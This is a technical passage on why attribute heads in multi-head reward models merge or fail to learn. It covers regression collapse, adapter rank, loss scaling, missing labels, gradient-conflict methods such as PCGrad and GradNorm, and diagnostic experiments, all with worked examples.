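Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern below the last layer in eight-layer networks and in image networks. Several of the final layers kept little except what was needed to predict the targets.

Rangamani and Unal's closest case to correlated attributes is a dataset of 240,000 examples with four measured running times for the same computation on a graphics processor. The four times are almost interchangeable, and the features in the collapsed layers had effectively one dimension. In a synthetic dataset with ten targets built from two underlying dimensions, the features had two dimensions. They see this as a strength because the network learns how the targets are related. It is a risk for attribute heads because the network may discard the small differences between their labels.

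On driving data, a weight decay of 0.005 produced collapse in the deeper layers, while values of 0.0005 and below did not. The models with less weight decay also had low training and test error, so keeping the extra dimensions did little harm to accuracy. No one has yet proved that collapse in deeper layers is optimal for several targets. For classifiers with more than two classes, earlier work found non-collapsed solutions of even lower rank.

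### How far this applies to reward models

None of these papers tests a reward model, and there are several reasons why the theorem might describe one poorly.

The formula for WWᵀ and the threshold at c assume squared error and a label for every head on every example. HelpSteer's ratings meet the second condition. SMORM, from Zhang and colleagues, does not meet it if the comparisons and ratings cover different responses, because the covariance between the preference label and the attribute labels then can't be computed. The Bradley–Terry loss uses no numerical labels, so the formula and threshold would not carry over to it, though a penalty could still favour shared features.

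The assumption of free features is also doubtful. A reward model starts from a pretrained backbone whose vectors already vary in many directions. The theorem does not apply if the backbone is frozen. With a low-rank adapter, weight decay shrinks the update BA towards zero, which pulls the backbone back towards its pretrained state, whereas the β term in the simplified model pulls h(x) itself towards zero. Full fine-tuning with weight decay on all the weights is closer to the theory. Even then, c is a product of two penalties in the simplified model, and a developer cannot read it from a configuration file, so the thresholds of 0.04 and 0.2 do not show which weight decay is safe.

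The 2024 experiments also ran until the weights had converged, which took 200,000 to 1.5 million epochs on the robotics data, while reward models often train for only a few epochs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) looked for the corresponding collapse in classifiers, where the features of each class converge to a single point. It found no strong evidence of this collapse within a standard training run, either in two image classifiers or in two text classifiers based on the language model BERT. Regression may behave differently, but this result suggests that many reward models stop well before the optimum the theorem describes.

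The closest measurement on real reward models comes from *reward-lens*, which compared ArmoRM, a model with several objectives, with a single-score model from Skywork. For each of four attributes, it identified the ten internal components that contributed most to the score. Any two attributes shared nine or ten of these components in the Skywork model but only six to eight in ArmoRM, so ArmoRM's objectives seem not to have merged completely. But two heads can use different components and still give highly correlated scores, and the comparison involves only one model of each kind. A direct test would be to train the same multi-head reward model at several levels of weight decay and check whether the correlation between its heads rises above the correlation between their labels.

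## Shared capacity and adapter rank

Weight decay can remove a difference between attributes even when the shared representation has room for it. Heads can also merge without any penalty on the weights if the representation has fewer dimensions than the attributes need. Adapter rank limits what training can change, which is different from limiting the number of shared dimensions. A developer who trains with a low-rank adapter may suspect a shortage of dimensions and raise the rank, but this often doesn't help the heads.

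### A linear model with r shared dimensions

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyses a linear model. Each response has a fixed feature vector u. A shared matrix M turns u into r numbers, z = Mᵀu, and head k computes the score aₖ · z. This is equivalent to applying the weights Maₖ to u. Training adjusts M and all the aₖ to minimise the sum of the heads' squared errors.

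A head trained alone would reach an ordinary regression solution, θₖ. With K heads and r at least K, the shared model can reproduce all of these solutions, because the columns of M can be θ₁ to θ_K and each aₖ can select its own column. Every head then reaches its own optimum without interference or help from the others, so a head with few labels overfits just as it would alone.

If r is smaller than K, the heads cannot all reach their solutions θₖ unless the solutions happen to lie in a space of r dimensions, for example because two of them are proportional. Wu and colleagues work out the case where the heads have labels for the same responses. M then keeps the r principal directions (the combinations with the most variance) of the part of the labels that u can predict, and drops the rest.

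### Correctness and clarity in one dimension

Take r = 1, and suppose that u contains enough information to predict both labels exactly. Each response now has a single number z, and each head can only multiply it by a constant. The labels vary much more along their sum than along their difference, so z follows the sum. Each head then picks the multiplier that minimises its own error, and both arrive at

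s₁ = s₂ = (y₁ + y₂)/2

Both heads output the average of the two labels. This average has variance 0.9 and covariance 0.9 with each label, so its correlation with either label is

0.9/√0.9 = √0.9 ≈ 0.95

The squared error is only 0.1 per head. As with strong weight decay, each head looks accurate against its own labels, even though the clarity head predicts correctness as well as it predicts clarity. Both accounts of the metal spoon score 0 on both heads.

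The errors here are (y₂ − y₁)/2 and (y₁ − y₂)/2, so they correlate at −1, whereas those in the weight-decay example were uncorrelated. Noise in real labels would weaken this correlation, but a clearly negative value would still point to a lack of dimensions.

Changing the loss weights does not separate the heads. If correctness has four times the weight of clarity, z moves towards correctness, but the heads still share one score, which correlates at 0.99 with correctness and 0.86 with clarity.

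### One dimension for unrelated attributes

The same limit can leave a head unlearned. Suppose that correctness and clarity labels are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.81. The total squared error falls by 1 if z follows correctness, by 0.81 if it follows clarity, and by an amount in between if it mixes the two. The best z therefore follows correctness alone, and the clarity head gives every response the average clarity rating. The result would be the same if the clarity variance were 0.99.

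The loss weights multiply the variances, so a small change in the weights can switch which head fails. With a weight of 1.5, for example, clarity has a weighted variance of 1.215 and completely displaces correctness.

Standardising the labels does not help here, although it would have fixed the unlearned head in the weight-decay example. With two uncorrelated labels of variance 1, every mixture gives a total error of 1. An equal mixture makes the heads identical, each correlating at 0.71 with its own labels. For K unrelated tasks of equal size, Wu and colleagues show that the error is K − r.

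They also propose setting each task's loss weight by how much of its solution lies within the top r directions of all the solutions together, reasoning that the remainder is probably label noise. For 14 conditions labelled on chest X-rays, this raised the average area under the ROC curve by 0.4 percentage points compared with equal weights. The method is riskier for attribute heads. If an attribute has little in common with the others, its solution lies mostly outside the top directions, so it would get a low weight and its head would be more likely to go unlearned.

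### What the heads gain from a compromise

Too few dimensions can also improve the heads. When r is smaller than K, the labels for every attribute help determine M, so a head with few labels of its own can use directions learned reliably from the other heads' labels.

Wu and colleagues tested this on six text classification tasks with an LSTM, an older type of language network, varying its output size from 5 to 500. The shared network did best at size 100, averaging 85.1% accuracy. Separate networks, each at its own best size, averaged 82.6% with a combined size of 1,205.

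The effect of sharing a network varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on question types fell from 85.7% to 78.7% when the tasks shared a network, while accuracy on customer reviews rose from 73.2% to 78.7%. The average gain came entirely from two film-review tasks. On the other four tasks, the shared network averaged 83.5% and the separate networks 84.3%. The two film datasets draw on the same collection of reviews, so overlap between them may account for some of the gain.

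Data for one attribute does not always improve the score for a similar one. In a simulation with r = 1, Wu and colleagues used pairs of tasks whose solutions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Adding data from the second task improved performance on the first if the inputs of both varied along the same directions. If the inputs varied along different directions, the second task's data determined M accurately only in directions that mattered little for the first, and adding it reduced performance on the first task until there was a lot of it. This could affect a reward model such as SMORM, which can take its comparisons and its ratings from different datasets.

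### Khan's bound on shared information

The linear model counts dimensions. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, counts information instead, so his result also covers nonlinear models. Let z be the shared representation. If z can hold at most C bits of information about a response, then

I(z; y₁) + … + I(z; y_K) ≤ C + TC

Here I(z; yₖ) is the mutual information between z and the label yₖ, the number of bits z provides about that label. TC is the total correlation of the labels, the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It measures how much the labels repeat each other, and for two labels it equals their mutual information. In words, the sum of the information z provides about each label is at most the shared capacity plus the total correlation.

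The bound follows from an exact identity. For two labels,

I(z; y₁) + I(z; y₂) = I(z; y₁, y₂) + TC − TC(given z)

The first term on the right cannot exceed C, because z cannot carry more information about the labels than it carries about the response. The last term, which Khan calls residual coupling, is the dependence that remains between the labels once z is known. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives the bound.

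If the labels are normally distributed, a score that correlates at q with a label provides −½ log₂(1 − q²) bits about it, so a correlation of 0.95 takes about 1.68 bits. Labels that correlate at 0.8 have a redundancy of 0.74 bits, so z must hold at least 2 × 1.68 − 0.74 = 2.62 bits for both heads to reach 0.95. With uncorrelated labels it would need 3.36 bits, and with K unrelated attributes the requirement grows in proportion to K. If a developer adds unrelated attributes without increasing the capacity, some heads must get worse.

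Residual coupling is large when two heads have merged for lack of dimensions. If z is the average of correctness and clarity, z and one label determine the other label. Khan estimates the coupling from the correlations between the heads' errors. The estimate would be high in the one-dimensional example, where the errors correlate at −1, and near zero in the weight-decay example.

Khan also derives a rule for when to split a shared representation into several smaller ones with the same total capacity. For two attributes, splitting adds TC(given z) − TC bits of information about the labels, so it helps if conditioning on z makes the labels more dependent on each other. Khan calls this condition necessary and sufficient, but the proof assumes that every representation, shared or separate, uses all its capacity to encode information about the labels. Without this assumption, the formula has another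 term, which could be positive or negative.

### From adapter rank to capacity

Bits and dimensions are not interchangeable. One exact real number can hold unlimited information, which is why both heads could reach 0.95 with r = 1. To connect capacity to adapter rank, Khan therefore adds noise. He treats the r outputs of the adapter's matrix A as the shared representation and adds normally distributed noise of variance σ² to each. If the squared entries of A sum to at most κ, and λ is the variance of the input along its most variable direction, then

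C ≤ (r/2) log₂(1 + κλ/(rσ²))

The bound rises with rank, but by less and less if κ is fixed. When κλ/σ² = 10, for example, it is 1.7 bits at rank 1, 2.6 at rank 2 and 4.7 at rank 8, and it never exceeds 7.2. Khan concludes that a single adapter shared by unrelated tasks should soon gain little from further increases in rank.

A developer cannot use this formula to choose a rank. A real adapter adds no such noise, so σ and the resulting number of bits are arbitrary. The formula also treats the adapter as the only route from the input to the heads, although most of the information reaches them through the frozen weights.

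### Khan's experiments with clustered adapters

Khan tested the idea on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions. He treated the twelve most frequent labels as separate tasks, each with its own output head on a frozen BERT model. He compared a single adapter shared by all twelve tasks with six adapters, each shared by a cluster of emotions whose training gradients pointed in similar directions. The ranks of the six adapters added up to the rank of the single one.

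Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the twelve heads. The area for one head is the probability that it ranks a text with its emotion above a text without it. Random ranking gives 0.5.

| Total rank | One shared adapter | Six clustered adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | not possible |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.805 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.809 |
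| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

At rank 12, some heads on the shared adapter learned very little. The approval head scored 0.494, no better than chance, while the gratitude head scored 0.982. With clustered adapters, approval rose to 0.620 and amusement rose from 0.564 to 0.809, though optimism fell from 0.653 to 0.585. The clustered models also had lower estimated residual coupling.

These results show that separating the adapters helped, but they are poor evidence that a lack of capacity was the problem. The shared adapter did best at the lowest rank. An adapter of rank 32 can represent every update that one of rank 4 can, so if it does worse, the likely cause is the training. The six clustered adapters also beat a shared adapter of rank 32 when their total rank was 8, an average of 1.3 each.

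In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in an appendix, a shared adapter of rank 4 scored 0.725 with ordinary training and 0.903 with PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's. The PCGrad score is higher than any clustered result. GradNorm, which adjusts the loss weights to balance the sizes of the gradients, reached 0.894. So the shared adapter had enough capacity for much better heads than ordinary training produced.

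Having several clusters mattered more than how they were chosen. At rank 8, random clusters of the same sizes as Khan's averaged 0.800, about four-fifths of the way from the shared adapter's score to that of Khan's clusters. The remaining difference between random clusters and Khan's was not significant (p = 0.089). In the earlier version at rank 12, random clusters scored 0.824 and chosen ones 0.827.

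On eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, the differences were smaller. The shared adapter scored between 0.709 and 0.715 at every total rank from 2 to 64. Clustered adapters scored 0.723 at rank 8, and private adapters, one per task, rose from 0.720 at rank 8 to 0.730 at rank 64. The shared adapter's flat scores fit Khan's prediction of early saturation, but they would also be flat if rank had never limited performance.

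### Why a low-rank adapter need not merge the heads

In the model that Wu and colleagues analyse, everything the heads know about a response passes through r numbers. In a language model with an adapter, it does not. If v is the input to a layer, the layer computes

W′v = Wv + BAv

The rank r limits only the adapter's output, BAv, to r directions. The frozen part, Wv, varies in as many directions as it did before training, so even with r = 1 the hidden state h(x) can vary in thousands of dimensions, and two heads can depend on different ones. Each adapted matrix also has its own update, so rank 1 does not limit the whole model to one direction. Rank-1 adapters on most of the matrices in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model have 2.7 million trainable parameters in total.

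A low rank limits how much information an adapter can destroy. Adding BA to W can lower the matrix's rank by at most r, so a rank-1 adapter can cancel at most one direction of the matrix's output. But the correctness and clarity heads differ in only one direction, so even a rank-1 adapter could remove the difference between their scores.

Whether the heads can differ depends first on the frozen features. If the difference between correctness and clarity is already a linear function of h(x) before training, the heads could separate the two attributes without an adapter, because regressions on a frozen backbone are independent of each other. In that case, they would not need a higher adapter rank.

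Suppose the frozen features reflect general polish but not whether an explanation is true. The adapter must then build the missing feature in earlier layers, because changing the last matrix before the heads would rarely be enough. If that matrix is invertible, a head can already compute any linear function of the matrix's input by choosing suitable weights. Changes in earlier layers pass through nonlinear steps and can produce features that no head could have computed. A higher rank may help here, but the rank required depends on how hard the feature is to compute, not simply on the number of heads.

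### What happens when developers raise the rank

A higher adapter rank has sometimes helped a great deal in language models trained on many tasks. Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *From Isolation to Alignment*, trained single adapters on a mixture of ten kinds of task and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from 43.2 at rank 4 to 46.7 at rank 8 and 49.5 at rank 10.

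Another result in the same paper suggests that representational capacity was not the whole reason. The researchers tested M-LoRA, which has one matrix A of rank 4 and several B matrices whose outputs it adds. The sum B₁A + B₂A + … equals (B₁ + B₂ + …)A, a single update of rank 4, though the total change to W could have rank 8 because M-LoRA starts from random matrices and subtracts their initial product from W. M-LoRA scored 49.7, well above ordinary adapters of rank 4 or 8. The extra B matrices must have improved training, since they did not allow updates of rank higher than 8.

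A higher rank can also severely reduce performance. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it for correct answers to hard mathematics problems. The model was a policy, not a reward model, but the study tested an unusually wide range of ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, between 76% and 79% at ranks 4 to 32, 73.1% at rank 64, and only 4.7% at rank 128.

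Kazakov and Javat examined the singular values of the updates and found that most of the change in the failed runs was in a few directions. An adapter with a nominal rank of 128 can therefore have a much lower effective rank. Larger batches did not prevent the collapse, but they also meant fewer training steps. Kazakov and Javat note that John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at high rank in earlier experiments, and attribute the difference to the batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. The threshold of 128 therefore does not carry over to other training recipes.

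### A rank sweep for a multi-head reward model

To find out whether rank limits the correctness and clarity heads, a developer could train the same reward model at ranks 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64, where rank 0 means a frozen backbone. Each rank needs several random seeds and its own learning rate search. Adapter software often multiplies BA by a constant divided by r, so the size of the training steps can change with the rank, and a sweep with one learning rate might measure the effect of step size instead of rank. Weight decay on the adapter should be zero or very small throughout, so that its effect isn't mistaken for that of rank.

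For this test, the difference between the attributes is a better measure than the heads' correlations with their own labels, which are not sensitive enough. After standardising both heads' scores, the developer can measure how well s₁ − s₂ predicts y₁ − y₂, on the training data and on held-out responses. In the one-dimensional example, adding a second dimension would take s₁ − s₂ from not predicting y₁ − y₂ to predicting it perfectly, but would raise those correlations only from 0.95 to 1.00.

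| As the rank rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Prediction of the difference improves on both sets, then levels off | Low-rank adapters could not build a feature that the heads needed |
| It improves on the training data only | The extra rank is fitting noise in the labels |
| It is poor and does not change | Something other than rank is the limit, such as the labels or the loss weights |
| It gets worse on the training data | Training has become less stable or less effective |

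The result at rank 0 shows how much of the difference the frozen features already contain. If it is close to the best result at any rank, an adapter can add little.

Two further checks would help to interpret an improvement. One is to train each attribute alone at the same rank. If clarity does well alone but badly alongside correctness, the problem comes from sharing, not just from the adapter's size. The other is to repeat training at the lowest ranks with a method such as PCGrad. If that closes the gap, the low-rank adapter had enough capacity, as in Khan's experiment, and the gradients were in conflict.

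### Separate adapters and their rivals

Giving each head its own adapter prevents errors on clarity from changing the features for correctness. But separate adapters take more computation and rule out any transfer between attributes, such as the gain SMORM's attribute heads got from joint training.

Khan's results leave it unclear how far to separate the tasks' adapters. On three of the GLUE tasks at a total rank of 8, clustered adapters averaged 0.817 accuracy, private adapters 0.795 and a shared adapter 0.773, but on all eight tasks at rank 64, private adapters did best.

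A design with fewer parameters shares one matrix A among several B matrices, and a small network called a router sets how much each B matrix contributes for a given input. Papers on this design call the B matrices "heads", although they are inside the backbone and are not output layers. In *R-LoRA* (2025), Liu, Chang and Wu trained one such method, HydraLoRA, on five tasks and found that its B matrices had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. They attribute this to the start of training, when all the B matrices are zero and receive the same input from A, so their first updates point in nearly the same direction.

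R-LoRA initializes the B matrices randomly and applies dropout, the random removal of inputs during training, separately to each. This lowered the similarity between the matrices to below 0.7. The score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 41.8 to 42.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 44.7 to 45.4 for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The same three researchers then argued against separation in *From Isolation to Alignment*. M-LoRA is R-LoRA without the router. Its B matrices had a median similarity above 0.85, yet it averaged 75.45 on five tasks, compared with 74.67 for R-LoRA. A single ordinary adapter also did about as well as the more complicated designs once its rank was high enough to match their parameter count. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 49.51 at rank 10, the same as R-LoRA. With a LLaMA model, it scored 42.21 at rank 30, compared with 42.24 for R-LoRA.

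High similarity was probably not what made M-LoRA better. Removing the router from HydraLoRA, which has no separate dropout, lowered its score by 0.46 points. In a further experiment by Liu and colleagues, dropout had the larger effect, at 1.63 points. Some of the differences are also too small to rely on, because the rank-10 adapter scored 48.36 in a second comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, more than a point lower than in the first.

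Liu and colleagues then proposed Align-LoRA, which deliberately makes the values of Av more alike across tasks. It summarises each task's values by their means and variances, and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between tasks, a measure of how far two distributions differ. With an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Align-LoRA scored 48.84 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44.89 for an ordinary adapter. A version with another measure of difference did worse than the ordinary adapter on both Qwen models in that comparison, although Liu and colleagues say that the principle does not depend on the measure.

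*UnoLoRA* also argues that one shared adapter can learn both what the tasks have in common and what is specific to each. By contrast, *D2MoRA* (Zuo, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties to keep the parts of an adapter orthogonal to each other, and reports better results than existing methods on eight benchmarks.

All of these methods deal with tasks that have different inputs, such as mathematics problems and questions about everyday physics, whereas attribute heads usually score the same responses. If every response is rated for both correctness and clarity, the values of Av have the same distribution for both attributes, and Align-LoRA's penalty is zero however similar the heads are. Its success is therefore no reason to want identical heads in a reward model. Very similar B matrices are also not a problem in a language model that gives good answers, but a reward model needs its attribute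 heads to differ.

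## Why one head can fail to learn

A clarity head can learn nothing even if the shared representation has room for clarity and weight decay is too weak to remove it. The raw loss may not show this. If the clarity ratings have variance 0.05, a head that gives every response the average rating has a squared error of only 0.05. Dividing each head's squared error by the variance of its labels gives a better measure, on which a value of 1 means the head has learned nothing. For comparisons, the corresponding value is log 2 (about 0.693), the Bradley–Terry loss of a head that scores both responses equally.

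### Loss scale

Suppose raters mark correctness from 0 to 4 and clarity from 0 to 1, and spread their ratings across both scales in the same proportions. The correctness labels then have four times the standard deviation of the clarity labels and 16 times the variance. Once each head predicts its own average rating, correctness accounts for 94% of an unweighted squared loss.

Each head would still reach its own best weights if the backbone were frozen, but when the backbone is trained too, the gradient from the correctness head moves h(x) in the direction −e₁w₁. This gradient can become 16 times as large as the one from the clarity head, because the correctness errors are about four times as large and fitting the larger labels also makes the correctness weight vector about four times as long. The backbone then learns features for correctness, and the clarity head has to use whatever those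 features contain. The normalised loss falls early for correctness and stays near 1 for clarity. Clarity may start to improve once the correctness errors have shrunk, but a short run can end before that.

The remedy is to standardise the labels or to set λₖ to 1 divided by the variance of yₖ. Both give the same loss, apart from the scale of the scores.

The optimiser also matters, because Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradient. A head's weights receive gradients from only one loss, so multiplying that loss by 16 doesn't change their steps. A backbone weight receives the sum of both gradients, and Adam's division scales both equally, so correctness stays as dominant as before. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed this in a small two-task experiment, where Adam was fully insensitive to loss scale when the backbone was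 fixed but only partly insensitive when it was trained.

Some developers give each task its own Adam optimiser. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling a task's gradients then has no effect, so the developer must scale that task's learning rate instead.

Standardising the ratings also helps when training with Adam, because it removes their average. Zhang and colleagues trained SMORM with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, an offset bₖ could move only about 0.005 in 1,000 steps, so if the ratings averaged 3, the weights would have to produce that average.

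### Noisy, nearly constant and missing labels

Noisy labels limit how well any head can appear to do. If two raters' clarity marks correlate at 0.25 and their errors are independent, even a perfect clarity score would correlate at only √0.25 = 0.5 with one rater's marks. A head that reaches 0.45 has learned most of what it could. Averaging three raters' marks would raise the limit to 0.71.

Standardising can do harm if the labels are nearly constant. If 98% of responses get 4 for clarity and 2% get 3, each 3 becomes −7 after standardising, and a few careless ratings can dominate the clarity loss. New ratings of responses that differ in clarity would help more than any change to the loss.

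Many datasets have clarity labels for only some responses. The usual solution is a masked loss. Let mᵢₖ be 1 if response i has a label for attribute k and 0 if it does not. Then

Lₖ = Σᵢ mᵢₖ(sₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢₖ)² / Σᵢ mᵢₖ

SMORM follows the same principle and averages each term of its loss only over the data with that kind of label.

One easy mistake is to fill in missing labels with the average rating. If one response in ten has a real label, chosen at random, the best clarity head shrinks its scores to a tenth of their proper size and explains only 10% of the variance in the filled-in labels. Another is to divide the clarity loss by the number of responses in the batch instead of the number of labels, which would cut the weight of clarity to a tenth.

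Training can still be erratic with the correct formula. If 5% of responses have clarity labels and each batch holds 16 responses, 44% of batches contain no clarity label and 37% contain exactly one. That single label determines the head's whole gradient for the step. Putting a fixed number of labelled responses in every batch avoids this.

A task with few labels can also suffer when another task has far more data. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network on about 800 hardness measurements and a varying number of resistivity measurements. The share of variance explained for hardness rose from 0.83 with 1,000 resistivity samples to 0.87 with 5,000, then fell to 0.76 with 25,000. The paper describes this drop as consistent with slight gradient conflict. But the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients was −0.0002, effectively zero, so a more likely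 explanation is that the larger task dominated.

### Conflicting gradients

Two losses can conflict only in the backbone, where the heads' gradients are summed. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes this for a language model with one output head per objective.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the weighted correctness and clarity losses with respect to the shared parameters, θ the angle between them, and ρ = ‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖. A small step of size η along −(g₁ + g₂) changes the clarity loss by about

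−η‖g₂‖²(1 + ρ cos θ)

If the gradients have equal length, a conflict can slow the fall in the clarity loss but not reverse it. If ρ = 4 and cos θ = −0.3, the bracket is −0.2 and the clarity loss rises. A conflict is therefore much more harmful when the gradients also differ in length.

In training, the sign is a clarity loss that rises while the correctness loss falls. Measuring θ directly takes a separate backward pass for each head, but there is a cheaper check at the hidden vectors. For squared error, the cosine between the two heads' gradients with respect to all the hidden vectors in a batch is

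cos(w₁, w₂) × Σe₁e₂ / √(Σe₁² · Σe₂²)

It is strongly negative if the weight vectors point the same way but the errors tend to have opposite signs.

PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), leaves the gradients alone unless g₁ · g₂ is negative. In that case it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂/‖g₂‖²) g₂

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂/‖g₁‖²) g₁

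The update then follows −(g₁′ + g₂′). In the example, this changes the bracket for clarity from −0.2 to 1 − cos²θ = 0.91, so both losses fall. Collecting terms gives

g₁′ + g₂′ = (1 + |cos θ|/ρ) g₁ + (1 + ρ|cos θ|) g₂

With ρ = 4 and cos θ = −0.3, PCGrad multiplies the correctness gradient by 1.075 and the clarity gradient by 2.2. This has the same effect as temporarily changing the loss weights, and *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that this equivalence holds for any number of tasks.

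PCGrad does not remove an imbalance in gradient size. In the example, the correctness loss still falls ρ² = 16 times as fast as the clarity loss. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on networks that solve differential equations, derives this quadratic dependence. Its method scales the projected gradients to equal length before adding them. For two heads, this scaling reduces the ratio from 16 to 4. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, PCGrad does almost nothing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports such a case in a model that interprets and generates images, where PCGrad gave about the same results as ordinary joint training.

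Gradient projection also can't separate heads that have already merged because the representation has too few dimensions. Those heads have the same weights and opposite errors, so their gradients on the backbone are opposite (g₁ = −g₂). Projection reduces both gradients to zero, and the backbone doesn't change.

### Balancing the losses

Loss balancing deals with size directly. If gₖ now stands for the gradient of the unweighted loss Lₖ, the basic idea of GradNorm is to keep λₖ‖gₖ‖ equal across heads, so that

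λₖ ∝ 1/‖gₖ‖

*AutoScale* (2025) lists this as a remedy for gradient dominance, which it treats separately from conflict. GradNorm updates the weights during training because the gradients change.

The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) combines two gradients, g₁ and g₂, into the shortest vector of the form αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α between 0 and 1. If the gradients for correctness and clarity are at right angles and have lengths 4 and 1, their weights are 1/17 and 16/17. Both losses then fall at the same rate, but the update points mostly along the smaller gradient. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) calls this a pathology. In a reward model, the smaller gradient might come from a head that has already finished learning.

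CAGrad is a compromise. As *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets out, it looks for the update d with the largest possible value of the smaller of g₁ · d and g₂ · d, subject to

‖d − ḡ‖ ≤ c‖ḡ‖

where ḡ is the average gradient and c is a constant below 1. The constraint keeps the update close to that of ordinary training.

It is doubtful whether these methods improve on well-chosen fixed weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) compared them on a range of language and vision tasks and found that fixed weights could match their results on both training and test data. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) cites other work in which even equal weights often did as well. It found that memory use was the main obstacle to gradient-based methods, but notes that searching for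 fixed weights takes a lot of computation when there are many tasks. A more recent method, MOSEL, matched or beat the gradient-based methods on small image tasks with weak conflicts, according to *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026).

In Khan's experiment with emotion labels, PCGrad greatly improved a shared adapter, but GradNorm, which changes only the loss weights, did nearly as well, so most of the gain did not depend on projection. For two attribute heads, it makes sense to standardise the labels first and then try a few fixed loss weights for the clarity head, such as 0.25, 1 and 4. If these fail, PCGrad takes fairly little compute to try with a low-rank adapter, because the shared gradients have few elements.

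### Comparisons between similar responses

A head trained on comparisons can also have trouble telling apart two responses whose hidden vectors are almost the same. This may happen with two explanations of the metal spoon that differ only in whether the metal "is colder" or "feels colder", even though only one is correct.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed how this weakens training. For one comparison, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the head's weights has length

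(1 − σ(s(x⁺) − s(x⁻))) × ‖h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)‖

The first factor measures the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two responses in the representation. The gradient for the backbone has a similar upper bound if nearby responses affect the backbone's weights in similar ways.

Suppose the hidden vectors for the two spoon explanations are 2 units apart and the head ranks the explanations wrongly by one point. The gradient has length 0.73 × 2 = 1.5. Another pair, 20 units apart, is already in the right order by two points, yet its gradient has length 0.12 × 20 = 2.4. The correctly ordered pair therefore has more influence on training than the wrongly ordered one. Squared error has much the same weakness, because if the errors on two responses are e and −e, their gradients add up to 2e times the difference between the hidden vectors.

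On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found that the gradient grew with distance even among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. Reasoning questions had the closest pairs and the weakest gradients. In a reward model with several heads, a developer could look for this problem by checking whether accuracy on held-out pairs is lowest among the closest ones.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

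μ / (‖h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a small constant. Xie and colleagues tested it on single-head models with two backbones and two datasets. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. There were some losses on other categories, the largest being 2.2 points on chat questions. The running average proved essential, since without it average accuracy in one setting fell from 72.3% with the ordinary loss to 67.8%.

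The method also gives more weight to pairs that are close because neither response is really better, so it needs reliable labels. With several heads, it also matters whether μ is a separate average for each head or a common average across them. Separate averages would rebalance the pairs within each head but leave the head's total weight about the same. If nearly all the correctness pairs are close and the clarity pairs are not, only a common average would strengthen correctness relative to clarity.

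### An easier feature

The error factor in the same formula can itself prevent a head from learning. Suppose the correct response is also the more polished one in a share p of the comparisons, and polish is easy to read from the representation. The correctness head learns polish first. Its loss is then lowest when it gives the more polished response a probability p of being preferred. The error factor is 1 − p on the pairs where polish gives the right answer and p on the others, so its average is

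2p(1 − p)

This average determines how strongly training pushes the head towards a feature that marks the correct response in every pair. It is 0.5 before training. Once the head has learned polish, it falls to 0.18 if p = 0.9 and 0.02 if p = 0.99. Training still pushes the head towards correctness, but may end before the push has much effect.

In such a case, the loss drops quickly and then levels off. The head does well on pairs where polish and correctness agree, but worse than chance where they disagree. Xie and colleagues' models show this second sign on RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and stylistic bias. In its easy category, the better response is detailed and the worse one concise, and in its hard category this is reversed. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy was 84.6% on the easy category and 29.5% on the hard one. NormBT raised the hard score only to 32.5%. The model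 seems to have relied on style, but we can't tell from these scores whether it learned style first.

The most direct remedy is to add comparisons in which the easy feature is misleading, such as an accurate but muddled account paired with a clear but wrong one. If the more polished response is correct in only half of the pairs, relying on polish no longer lowers the loss.

### Training the weak head alone

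To find out whether sharing the representation causes the failure, a developer can train the clarity head alone. This control should use the same clarity labels, backbone, adapter and starting weights as joint training, and train on each labelled response the same number of times. The developer should tune the learning rate separately for the control, because removing the other losses changes the size of the gradients in the backbone.

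| Clarity head alone | Clarity head in joint training | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | Does not learn | Loss weights, conflicting gradients, shared capacity |
| Does not learn | Does not learn | Labels, backbone, optimiser |
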